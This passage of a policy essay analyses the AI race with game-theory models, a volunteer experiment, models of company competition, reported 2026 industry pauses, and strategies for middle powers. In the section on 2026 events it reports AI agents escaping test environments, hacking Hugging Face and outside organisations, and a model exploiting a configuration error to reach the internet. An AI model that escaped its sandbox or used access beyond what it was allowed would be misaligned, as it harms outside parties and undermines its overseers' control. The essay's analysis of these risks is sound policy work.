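which holds for any C below about 2.33. A state that thinks catastrophe would be twice as bad as victory would be good is still tempted to break a moratorium, and a state that thinks it would be three times as bad is not.

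If the winner's advantage is 0.7, winning is worth as much as before, but losing is less bad because a safe defeat is worth 0.3. The value of a mutual pause rises to 0.65, and the temptation then disappears at a cost of about 1.33.

The table shows what a state can expect from each combination of choices when the winner takes all, for a moderate and a high cost of catastrophe.

| Outcome for a state | C = 1 | C = 4 |
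|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races while its rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| It pauses while its rival races | −0.15 | −0.60 |

When C is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (0.70 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against −0.15). Both therefore race and get 0.28, when they would have got 0.50 if both had paused. Promising to pause doesn't change this unless something punishes a state for breaking its promise, because each gains by cheating even if it trusts the other completely.

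When C is 4, the states are in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. If its rival races, a state still does better to race, because pausing would leave it with the same risk of catastrophe and no chance of winning. But if the rival pauses, the state now does better to pause too. A mutual pause is stable as long as each state believes the other will pause. A mutual race is just as stable, so the states can end up racing even if neither wants to.

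The confidence a state needs in its rival before pausing depends on the cost, C. In the simplified case with C at 4, a state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 63% chance that its rival will pause. If C is 10, a 27% chance is enough. This supports Katzke and Futerman's point that inspectors in a trust dilemma do not have to be certain that a rival is complying. The worse the alternative, the more doubt a state can accept.

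Katzke and Futerman also show how a well-informed government could race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as loss of control, it will take the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one. Its decision depends as much on its estimate of Chinese behaviour as on its view of the technology, so evidence that brought the estimate for China below 10% would reverse the decision even if its view of the technology stayed the same.

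Some people who think racing is unavoidable accept that AI could be catastrophic. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a state can build a bomb without using it, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A state that held back could not retaliate. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if doom is much more than 50% likely. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, replies that this overlooks how bad doom would be. In the post's model, if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. A 50% threshold would be right only if doom were as bad as victory is good.

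Such figures can be compared directly only if they are measured from the same zero point. At a 15% risk, the crossover in the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* comes when doom is about 5.67 times as bad as victory is good. This is the same result as the 2.33 from Roussel and colleagues, although it looks much more demanding. The forum post measures gains and losses from the present state of the world, while Roussel and colleagues, when the winner takes all, measure them from defeat.

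This reply only partly answers Ash's point about retaliation, because once a rival has started to race, pausing is a mistake in both columns of the table. The forum post shows that two states could keep an agreement they both believed in, but it does not explain how they would come to believe in it.

The results also depend on the assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. If racing carried a 5% risk, the lone racer in the simplified case would be tempted until a catastrophe was 9 times as bad as winning was good. With a 30% risk, that threshold would fall to 0.67 times. Two governments could therefore agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and still have different incentives to race because their scientists disagreed about how likely it was.

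### Four strategic worlds

In Roussel and colleagues' full model, racing alone improves a state's chances but does not guarantee victory. They identify four situations, which they call worlds.

In the Preemption world, both states race because each fears the other's advantage more than it fears catastrophe. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma and is most likely when the two states are nearly tied. The Trust world is a trust dilemma, in which each state would pause if it were confident that the other would too. In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so bad that each state pauses whatever the other does.

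In their formulas, when luck matters more, cutting corners is less likely to win the race, so states have less reason to do it. If uncertainty is 0.1 and the winner takes all, a state that races alone against an equal wins 82% of the time. Preemption then lasts until the harm from a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the prize, Trust extends from there to about 8.9 times the prize, and Safe Harmony lies beyond. If uncertainty is 0.2, the lone racer wins only 68% of the time, and Trust begins at about 0.8 times the prize and Safe Harmony at about 2.2 times.

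Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In their equations, however, one of the two states always develops it, so σ measures how unpredictable the winner is. Doubt about feasibility might instead make a race look like a waste of money or a moratorium look unnecessary.

The last world, Subversion, arises only when one state is clearly ahead. If the capability gap is 0.3, uncertainty is 0.1 and the winner takes all, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to pause rather than take the risk of racing, even if its rival races. The laggard has about a 5% chance of winning if both pause and an 18% chance if it races alone, so it races unless it considers catastrophe more than about 3.9 times as bad as winning is good. The leader then faces the risk the laggard creates, even though it has paused itself. In the older model, a large lead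 was enough for safety because the laggard knew it couldn't catch up, but in this one the laggard might win by luck.

A government that wants a moratorium would need a different approach in each of these worlds. In the Trust world, it would try to build assurance through inspection, communication and visible restraint. Assurance would not help in Preemption, where a state that was certain its rival had paused would be even more willing to race. Someone would first have to reduce the winner's advantage, raise the perceived harm of a catastrophe or penalize racing. In Subversion, the government would need to put pressure on the laggard in particular, or offer it something that makes second place more acceptable.

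Nobody can say with confidence which world the United States and China are in. Roussel and colleagues think competition still dominates and the room for a moratorium is limited but growing. As evidence, they cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which has more than 30,000 signatories, and a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. They also cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 and the safety institutes that followed.

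This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office and rejected global regulation. It also measures worry about AI, whereas C is the ratio between the danger and the prize. A government that becomes convinced that superintelligence is possible may raise its estimates of both, and if both double, C doesn't change.

The model leaves out several things that might matter, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that states choose once, although real governments can watch each other and change course. It also assumes that the race ends when one state succeeds, although a loser might carry on and build a dangerous system too. Finally, it treats each state as a single mind with a single set of preferences. An American president facing an election could value a short lead far more than the model suggests, and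 care less about a catastrophe that might come after he leaves office.

### How people behaved in a small race

A model shows what rational players would do, but there is little direct evidence on whether real people respond to a rival in the same way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this online with pairs of volunteers, each playing a company developing a technology.

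In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. When one player chose Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. Two Unsafe players earned 2 units each, and two Safe players earned 1 each. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2.

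Only the winner risked a setback at the end, which would wipe out everything they had earned. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

An earlier theoretical model gave reason to expect that the maximum would matter. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated population of developers who copy whichever strategies earn most. When the prize is close and unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast, everyone is better off with safe development once the risk of a setback exceeds about 33%. Yet developers keep choosing unsafe methods until the risk passes about 78%, so between those values their private interest conflicts with the common interest. Below about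 33%, taking risks is better for the group too, so not every fast race calls for restraint.

The results contradicted the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting data. In the main sample, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time after the opening round whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had expected more caution at 90%. A player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, also did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10% after the early results surprised them, and those players took more risks, choosing Unsafe 64% of the time.

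Among the other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs, the clearest was that players responded to their rival's previous move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had played Unsafe in the previous round as if the rival had played Safe. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to take more risks later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the association was statistically significant only in an analysis that also accounted for the opening move (p = 0.048). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, if anything. Even the response to a rival's last move narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in the preregistered form of the analysis, which allows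 for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The researchers searched for all of these patterns after seeing the data, and they say the patterns do not establish cause and effect.

The experiment therefore gives modest support to one part of the theory, that people match a rival's risks. It can't show that competition made them reckless, because there was no comparison group that developed the same technology without a rival. Two Unsafe players also earned more per round than two Safe ones, so players may have taken some of the risks just to earn more money.

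These pairs of players differ greatly from two nuclear powers. The players risked only a few pounds of their own, and a setback never harmed the other player, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm both states and everyone else. The experiment leaves out this shared danger, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. The players also could not talk, sign an agreement or stop the race. Each decided alone within two minutes, while a government decides through ministries, generals and companies that want different things.

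After each round, they could see on the screen exactly what the rival had chosen, how far it had come and how much risk it had built up, an advantage no government has.

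## How competition between AI companies sets the pace

Companies, not governments, decide when most frontier training runs begin and how much testing to do before a release. Like a state, a company that takes more care than its rivals may lose to them, but it can lose faster and in more ways than a state can.

### What the companies compete for

An AI company that falls behind can lose customers to a better model within months, and researchers to a richer employer, while a state that falls behind keeps its territory, army and tax revenue. AI companies also depend on investors to pay for data centres long before those earn a profit. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest offering in history. Its managers now answer to public shareholders if a rival pulls ahead.

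The companies also share a danger, because an AI system that escapes one company's control could ruin all of them. Rival states share this danger too, but no higher authority governs the United States and China the way the US government governs American companies.

The race between companies and the race between countries intensify each other. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. An American company can therefore cite both its domestic rivals and China as reasons not to wait. Trump and Bessent treat the companies' lead as something to protect, and without rules each company has to worry about the others. The companies' own warnings may add to the pressure. When Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI models were "tools of global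 and national strategic consequence", he was arguing for stronger safeguards, but a foreign government could read the same words as a reason to hurry.

### The prize and the ignored danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model follows three companies through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

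A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the business of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins commercial leadership, which is worth three times as much as one of those businesses. A company that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins leadership 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

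Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. A 1% reduction means lowering this sum by 0.01, which cuts the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point when risk is low.

If one rule bound all three companies, a month's delay would only postpone their profits, a loss Gan puts at 0.25%. The prize would not affect their decision, since one of them would win it at any speed. The companies would therefore accept any month's delay that removed at least 0.25%.

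A company that decides alone also has to consider the prize. Waiting a month while its rivals carry on lowers its expected winnings by the equivalent of 2.5%, so its total cost is 2.75%. And because it produces only a third of the hazard, its own delay removes only a third of what a joint delay would. It waits only if a month of joint delay would remove at least

3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%.

That is 33 times the threshold under a common rule. A one-month delay that removed 5% of cumulative hazard would be well worth it for the industry as a whole, but every company deciding alone would refuse it.

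| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

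The common rule nearly halts capability research. The companies still finish in 69 months because Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months, reaching nearly 3,000 times its starting level by the end.

In his abstract, Gan attributes the race mostly to the contest, but the contest's share depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if he does it first, but only 39% if he first makes each company count all the danger it creates. Neither figure is the true share, because the contest and the companies' failure to count all the danger multiply each other's effects.

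These results don't account for foreign competitors. If a rule delayed only American companies for 69 months, Chinese developers would have far more time than they need to close the gap Amodei describes. The version that caps the delay at 12 months is closer to what the United States could do alone, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### One cautious company, or one more rival

If one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06% while its rivals stay free to choose, they reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring. Most of that improvement comes from the cautious company itself, which almost stops adding to the danger. By Gan's formulas, the risk would be about 61% even if its rivals had not reacted.

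Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about leading by example. In their model, a company that can convincingly commit to slower and safer development causes its competitors to slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's model, how competitors react to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each would keep anyway, and with four, more than eight times that business. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly at the threshold, so the model gives little reason to expect either response.

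The two papers agree that more companies make the race more dangerous. In Gan's paper, each company in a larger field accounts for a smaller share of the total danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. For companies to accept a month of delay, it has to remove 5% of cumulative hazard if there are two companies and 10.6% if there are four. These figures assume that newcomers divide a fixed amount of danger among more companies. If each newcomer adds danger instead, companies may do less research as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

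Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases the share that goes to speed. They also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it safer if there are few firms. They see merit in a public project that puts safety first, so a new national developer would not necessarily join the race.

Open publication would slow the companies in Gan's model as much as a common rule would. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so the company would have to take into account all of the danger its research created.

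Real publication falls well short of this ideal. A company that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, and one that publishes only part of its work can still use the unpublished part to compete. Releasing an open-weight model doesn't share everything either, because the parameters don't reveal how the developer trained it or what it is working on next. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals and people who want to misuse the research.

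### Which numbers are assumptions

The 18 months is an input to the model, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of companies. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and adjusted the value of a head start until the model reproduced that share. Nobody has measured the size of the prize, the danger, or the rate at which safety research reduces it. The 69 months follow from these assumptions, so the gap between 18 and 69 months illustrates how the incentives work but does not forecast how long a takeoff would last.

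In Gan's checks, a common rule still cuts the risk to 3.8% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. But the contest then explains less of the difference, 44% on average over the two orders of calculation, down from 65%. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of a head start can reproduce the assumed racing speed, because impatience and the ignored danger alone would push companies past it. Median answers in surveys of AI researchers are below 12%. Those surveys don't ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but a reader who accepts their figures has little reason to blame the contest.

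The model also leaves out income from customers during the takeoff. Its four racing companies can therefore spend 95% of their compute on capability research and 5% on safety, leaving none to serve customers. Real companies need revenue, so they would have to reserve some compute for customers.

### Whether rivals could slow down without a law

In Gan's model, each company chooses a speed once and keeps to it, so none can respond to a rival's restraint by slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Their model has a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research advances. There is no danger while the leading company stays at or below the threshold, but above it a disaster can end both companies' profits.

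A numerical example shows when the companies can hold back. Suppose that one unit of progress adds 2 to a company's rate of profit growth and takes 1 from its rival's, and that the threshold rises at half of full speed. If both companies race instead of keeping to the threshold, each makes an extra half unit of progress, which adds 1 to its own rate of profit growth and takes 0.5 from its rival's, for a net gain of 0.5. If the monthly or yearly rate of disaster above the threshold is below 0.5, they cannot sustain a safe pace. If only one company slows down, it gives up its own half unit while its rival keeps racing, so its rate of profit growth falls by 1. Once the rate of disaster exceeds 1, a company would rather slow down alone for a while than race forever.

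Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the trust dilemma between states. The leader might slow down and let its rival catch up, hoping that both will then stay at the threshold. In one example, if the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with about 1.5% less value than if it had raced immediately. The loss from a failed attempt can therefore be small, but a profit-maximising company that expects the attempt to fail still won't make it.

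Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Companies have models that outsiders cannot see, so one company could race for months before its rivals found out and responded. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is in the middle range, companies can keep to a safe pace only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough. When the danger is high, they can keep to a safe pace whatever the delay. Faster safety research also makes restraint easier to sustain, as does any concern companies have for harm beyond the effect on their own profits.

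### What the companies did in 2026

Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* covers Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the prediction of Gan's model that a company keeps a burdensome promise only while doing so doesn't threaten its place in the race.

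A series of accidents followed. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software, and Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also hacked outside organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited as reasons for concern the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause on training models meant for release lasted two weeks, while the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

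Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". By then some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that called for companies to coordinate their pace. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools this would require. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it.

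Amodei argued in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities until safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support. Eight days after the essay, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after a pause of 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, had also found weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs of those weaknesses, according to The Straits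 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

These pauses are weak evidence about whether companies can restrain a race. A company whose agents hack other organisations faces lawsuits and angry customers, so it has a selfish reason to stop and fix the fault. In Gan's model, by contrast, the danger falls on everyone, so a company has reason to ignore it.

Anthropic's next delay is a better test, because Amodei says no accident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Smaller experiments continue, and UA.News says they will make up for part of the lost time. The delay was still in effect in early December, and Amodei has said he will extend it if he is not satisfied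 with progress on security.

A company that cared only about its place in Gan's contest would not have given up those weeks. Anthropic may care about harm beyond its own profits, or it may expect better security to win customers. Its six weeks of restraint are few compared with the more than four years that a common rule would add in Gan's model. They are also too recent to show whether rivals will slow down in response. Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, but these would not slow a company that was still below them.

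Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. His proposals include compulsory testing, limits on using AI to build better AI and measures to control the pace of development. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that companies have a commercial reason to ask for such laws, since a rule for the whole industry relieves each company of the pressure to cut corners. Critics suspect that regulation would mainly protect established companies from new competitors. A company can have both motives, so a government should judge a proposed rule by which companies it binds and what it limits.

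### The White House Accord

The American government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models do what their developers intend) and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further oversight. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Its text says only that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

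In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race because it doesn't change what a company gains from speed. Audits could still make the race safer if they led companies to do more safety research. If every company raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Companies would offset some of the benefit by racing faster in response. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4.1%.

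The accord has had at least one visible effect. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which it linked to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors will examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research, one of the four, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they are getting less access than Altman promised in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

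Such assessors could tell the public whether OpenAI's safeguards work, but their first assignments don't include telling rivals how fast OpenAI's unreleased models are improving. The companies Fudenberg and Koh describe need that information before they can trust one another to slow down.

### Governments without a frontier company

A government that hosts none of these companies cannot set their research budgets, and it should not plan around their pauses. An 11-day halt is too short for a health ministry to test its systems, let alone change supplier. OpenAI also took three weeks to disclose the 1 October restart, so a foreign regulator relying on public statements would have thought the halt was still in force.

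Such governments can trade contracts or market access for safety promises, usually from one company at a time. These promises may protect the country's users, but they are unlikely to slow the race unless they also bind the company's rivals, including Chinese ones. A minister who is offered a pledge about the pace of development should therefore ask what happens if a competitor doesn't sign.

On 21 September Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries called for common standards, verification and compulsory testing before companies deploy AI systems. They did not ask outright for a slowdown, and neither the United States nor China joined them. Testing just before deployment could catch a dangerous model, but by then its developer may have been using it internally for months, possibly to build the next one. A government that also wants to influence the pace of development needs inspectors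 to report on models before their developers decide to release them.

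## What an outside country can change, and how to test whether it did

The game-theory models of the race describe only the racers, so applying them to outside countries such as Canada or Kenya is an untested inference. They are still useful to such governments because only a few variables in them make a race safer or more dangerous. A policy that changes none of these variables seems unlikely to affect the race.

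| Variable | Safer direction | What an outside government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's advantage | Lower | Keep trading with whichever side comes second, and press for the loser to get a share of the benefits |
| Hostility | Lower | Host talks and help each side tell the other about accidents |
| Perceived cost of losing control | Higher, in both leading states | Investigate accidents, test released models and publish the results |
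| Capability gap | Depends on the race | Supply or withhold chips, chipmaking machines, electricity and sites for data centres |
| Number of racers | Usually lower | Refrain from funding another frontier developer |
| Trust and verification | Higher | Train neutral inspectors, develop monitoring tools and keep records of chip sales |

### When the same step backfires

Winner's advantage and hostility enter the formulas in the same way, since both determine how bad it is to lose to a rival whose AI works. But the winner's advantage depends on what the winner could do to the loser, while hostility depends on how much the loser resents or fears what the winner would do.

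An outside country can raise the winner's advantage by promising its industry to one side. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, imagines such a deal in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*. Germany or Japan would offer the United States an industrial base that advanced AI would make far more productive, and would get access to models and protection in return. This might protect Germany or Japan well, but it would also make an American victory more valuable, and more frightening to China.

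Warnings about loss of control do not always encourage restraint. In the models, the decision to race depends on the harm relative to the prize, and a demonstration in which an AI system breaks into a foreign network may alarm safety officials while also making the technology more attractive to generals. A government may also become more worried, but not enough to stop racing. If a warning persuades only the front-runner, the front-runner may pause while its rival continues.

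Neither widening nor narrowing the capability gap is always right. In one model, a large lead gives the front-runner time for precautions, while in another, the laggard keeps racing in the hope of a lucky win. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead so that it has more time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations.

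Countries that make chips and chipmaking machines could help by refusing to sell them to China, but a refusal can increase hostility enough to cancel the benefit. Refusing also gives the target country a reason to find a substitute. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own producers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*).

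In the models of competition between companies, a new developer usually makes the race more dangerous, though a public project that put safety first might be an exception. A government can also keep a weak competitor in the race by investing in it or giving it a large contract.

Inspectors help in a trust dilemma, but they aren't enough on their own in a prisoner's dilemma. They could also make a race more dangerous by revealing how capable each side is. Fist and colleagues recommend speeding up work on verification technology for parties that distrust each other. An outside country with good engineers could start that work before either side agrees to inspections.

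### Protect, broker, restrain or accept

Leicht would leave most of these variables alone and protect the country first. His roadmap advises governments to stay out of a race they can't win, buy only enough compute to run essential models at home, and find a sector outside AI that limits what cheap intelligence can achieve, such as robotics or factory production. They could then trade their strength in that sector for access to AI. In January 2026 Leicht argued for "pivoting from global governance to national interests". More recently, in an interview published by Tom Reed, he argued that middle powers should build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. This plan would add a competitor to the race, which he no longer considers unwinnable, at least for countries that pool their money.

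An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, starts from higher stakes. It expects American companies to build superintelligence, after which the United States might produce nearly all of the world's output. Its plan for democratic middle powers has two stages:

- While AI is advancing rapidly, they keep as much economic and military leverage as they can. They host data centres for frontier companies, invest in those companies and support American foreign policy. If the United States still denies them access, they threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China instead.
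- They use that leverage to ensure that superintelligence, once it exists, refuses to help the United States or China crush them.

The threat to switch to China protects a country only if it is believable, and carrying it out would narrow the capability gap between the United States and China. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, both states are most likely to race out of fear when they are nearly equal. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes that countries such as India, France and Japan pool their resources until they can credibly turn to open-weight models or chip designs of their own. That threat is less dangerous because, if it were carried out, American companies would lose customers but no more chips would go to China.

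The second stage could make the race safer. If the United States built a superintelligence that also refused to be used against China, China would have less to fear from coming second. But the refusal would have to survive retraining, replacement by a newer system and attempts to destroy the data centres. Forethought concedes that checking whether it would is more like predicting who would win a civil war than verifying a technical property. It also lists drawbacks of empowering middle powers, including a higher risk of war, fiercer competition and the possibility that alerting them to superintelligence would make it arrive sooner.

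Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that some countries can influence both leaders by acting as brokers between them. Tran calls them technological swing states: middle powers with advanced technology and room to choose their partners, but without the power to impose rules on everyone else. Tran argues that nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, and that companies and governments keep much of what they do know secret. Everyone else has to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, so a country trusted to run them gains influence.

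Tran's three cases use different methods:

- South Korea delays and hedges. It is an American ally, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. After the American controls of 2022, it obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese plants with American equipment.
- Singapore cooperates with each power on particular tasks. Industry groups have adopted its Model AI Governance Framework, first issued in 2019, as a template.
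- India tries to change what the negotiations are about. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations.

South Korea protected two companies, Singapore spread a template and India influenced wording. These are real achievements, but there is no evidence in these cases that either the United States or China slowed down by testing its models more carefully or delaying one. Tran does not claim to have a complete causal theory. A broker could do most to slow the race by verifying an agreement between the two countries, but experience auditing commercial AI would only partly prepare it to inspect a secret training run.

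Brokering between the United States and China may also be getting harder. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June 2026 and, three weeks later, became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. The US State Department has since warned that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while they take a substantive part in initiatives with "a competing vision for super intelligence", according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*.

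Advocates of collective restraint want outside countries to act on the race directly. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members admit AI companies to their combined markets only after compulsory testing and independent audits. Because the condition would apply to every company, none would fall behind its competitors in those markets by meeting it. Companies could still race on models that they used only internally, however, and the participating countries would have to stay united when one of them was offered a better deal, which may be difficult. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* describes a patchy response when Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for middle-power unity in January, with Brazil, India and South Africa unsure that Canada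 had a mandate to lead.

Others doubt that outside countries can do much. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Leicht (2025) argues in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* that middle powers do not control the chips, model weights or services they need, so their access depends on the leaders' foreign and trade policies. This describes most countries well, but it is less true of the few that make something the leaders cannot replace. Even those countries may find it easier to secure their own access than to slow anyone down.

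### Speed of progress and the frontier premium

How a country should protect itself depends partly on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie study published in October, describes four scenarios based on the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier premium. The frontier premium is the gap in usefulness between the best models and open or cheap alternatives.

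In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, partly because it has learned to prevent distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers). The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the motive and the means to restrict access. A middle power's best protection may then be a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off.

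Judging by their names, the other three scenarios seem to fit the remaining combinations as follows. Tiered Access fits slow progress with a large premium. The best models would still be worth having, and a country would have time to negotiate a place among the trusted users and build the secure data centres that this might require. Transform or Die fits fast progress with a small premium. Powerful models would be cheap and available to everyone, and countries that quickly reorganised their factories and public services would pull ahead. Adopt for Advantage fits slow progress with a small premium. AI would be more like an ordinary technology, and a country would gain most by using it well.

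A government doesn't have to guess which scenario will come true. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that leverage at a chokepoint is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to gather information and keep their options open, but warn that waiting for certainty can mean acting too late.

The two variables are not independent. If cheap models stay six months behind the best ones and progress doubles in speed, those six months will contain twice as much progress. The premium can therefore grow even if the time lag stays the same. How much that matters depends on the use. A translation service may work well enough with last year's model, but last year's defences may not protect a bank from attackers using the newest one. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht thinks the odds of needing the very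 best models for some purposes are high enough that a responsible government should not give up access to them.

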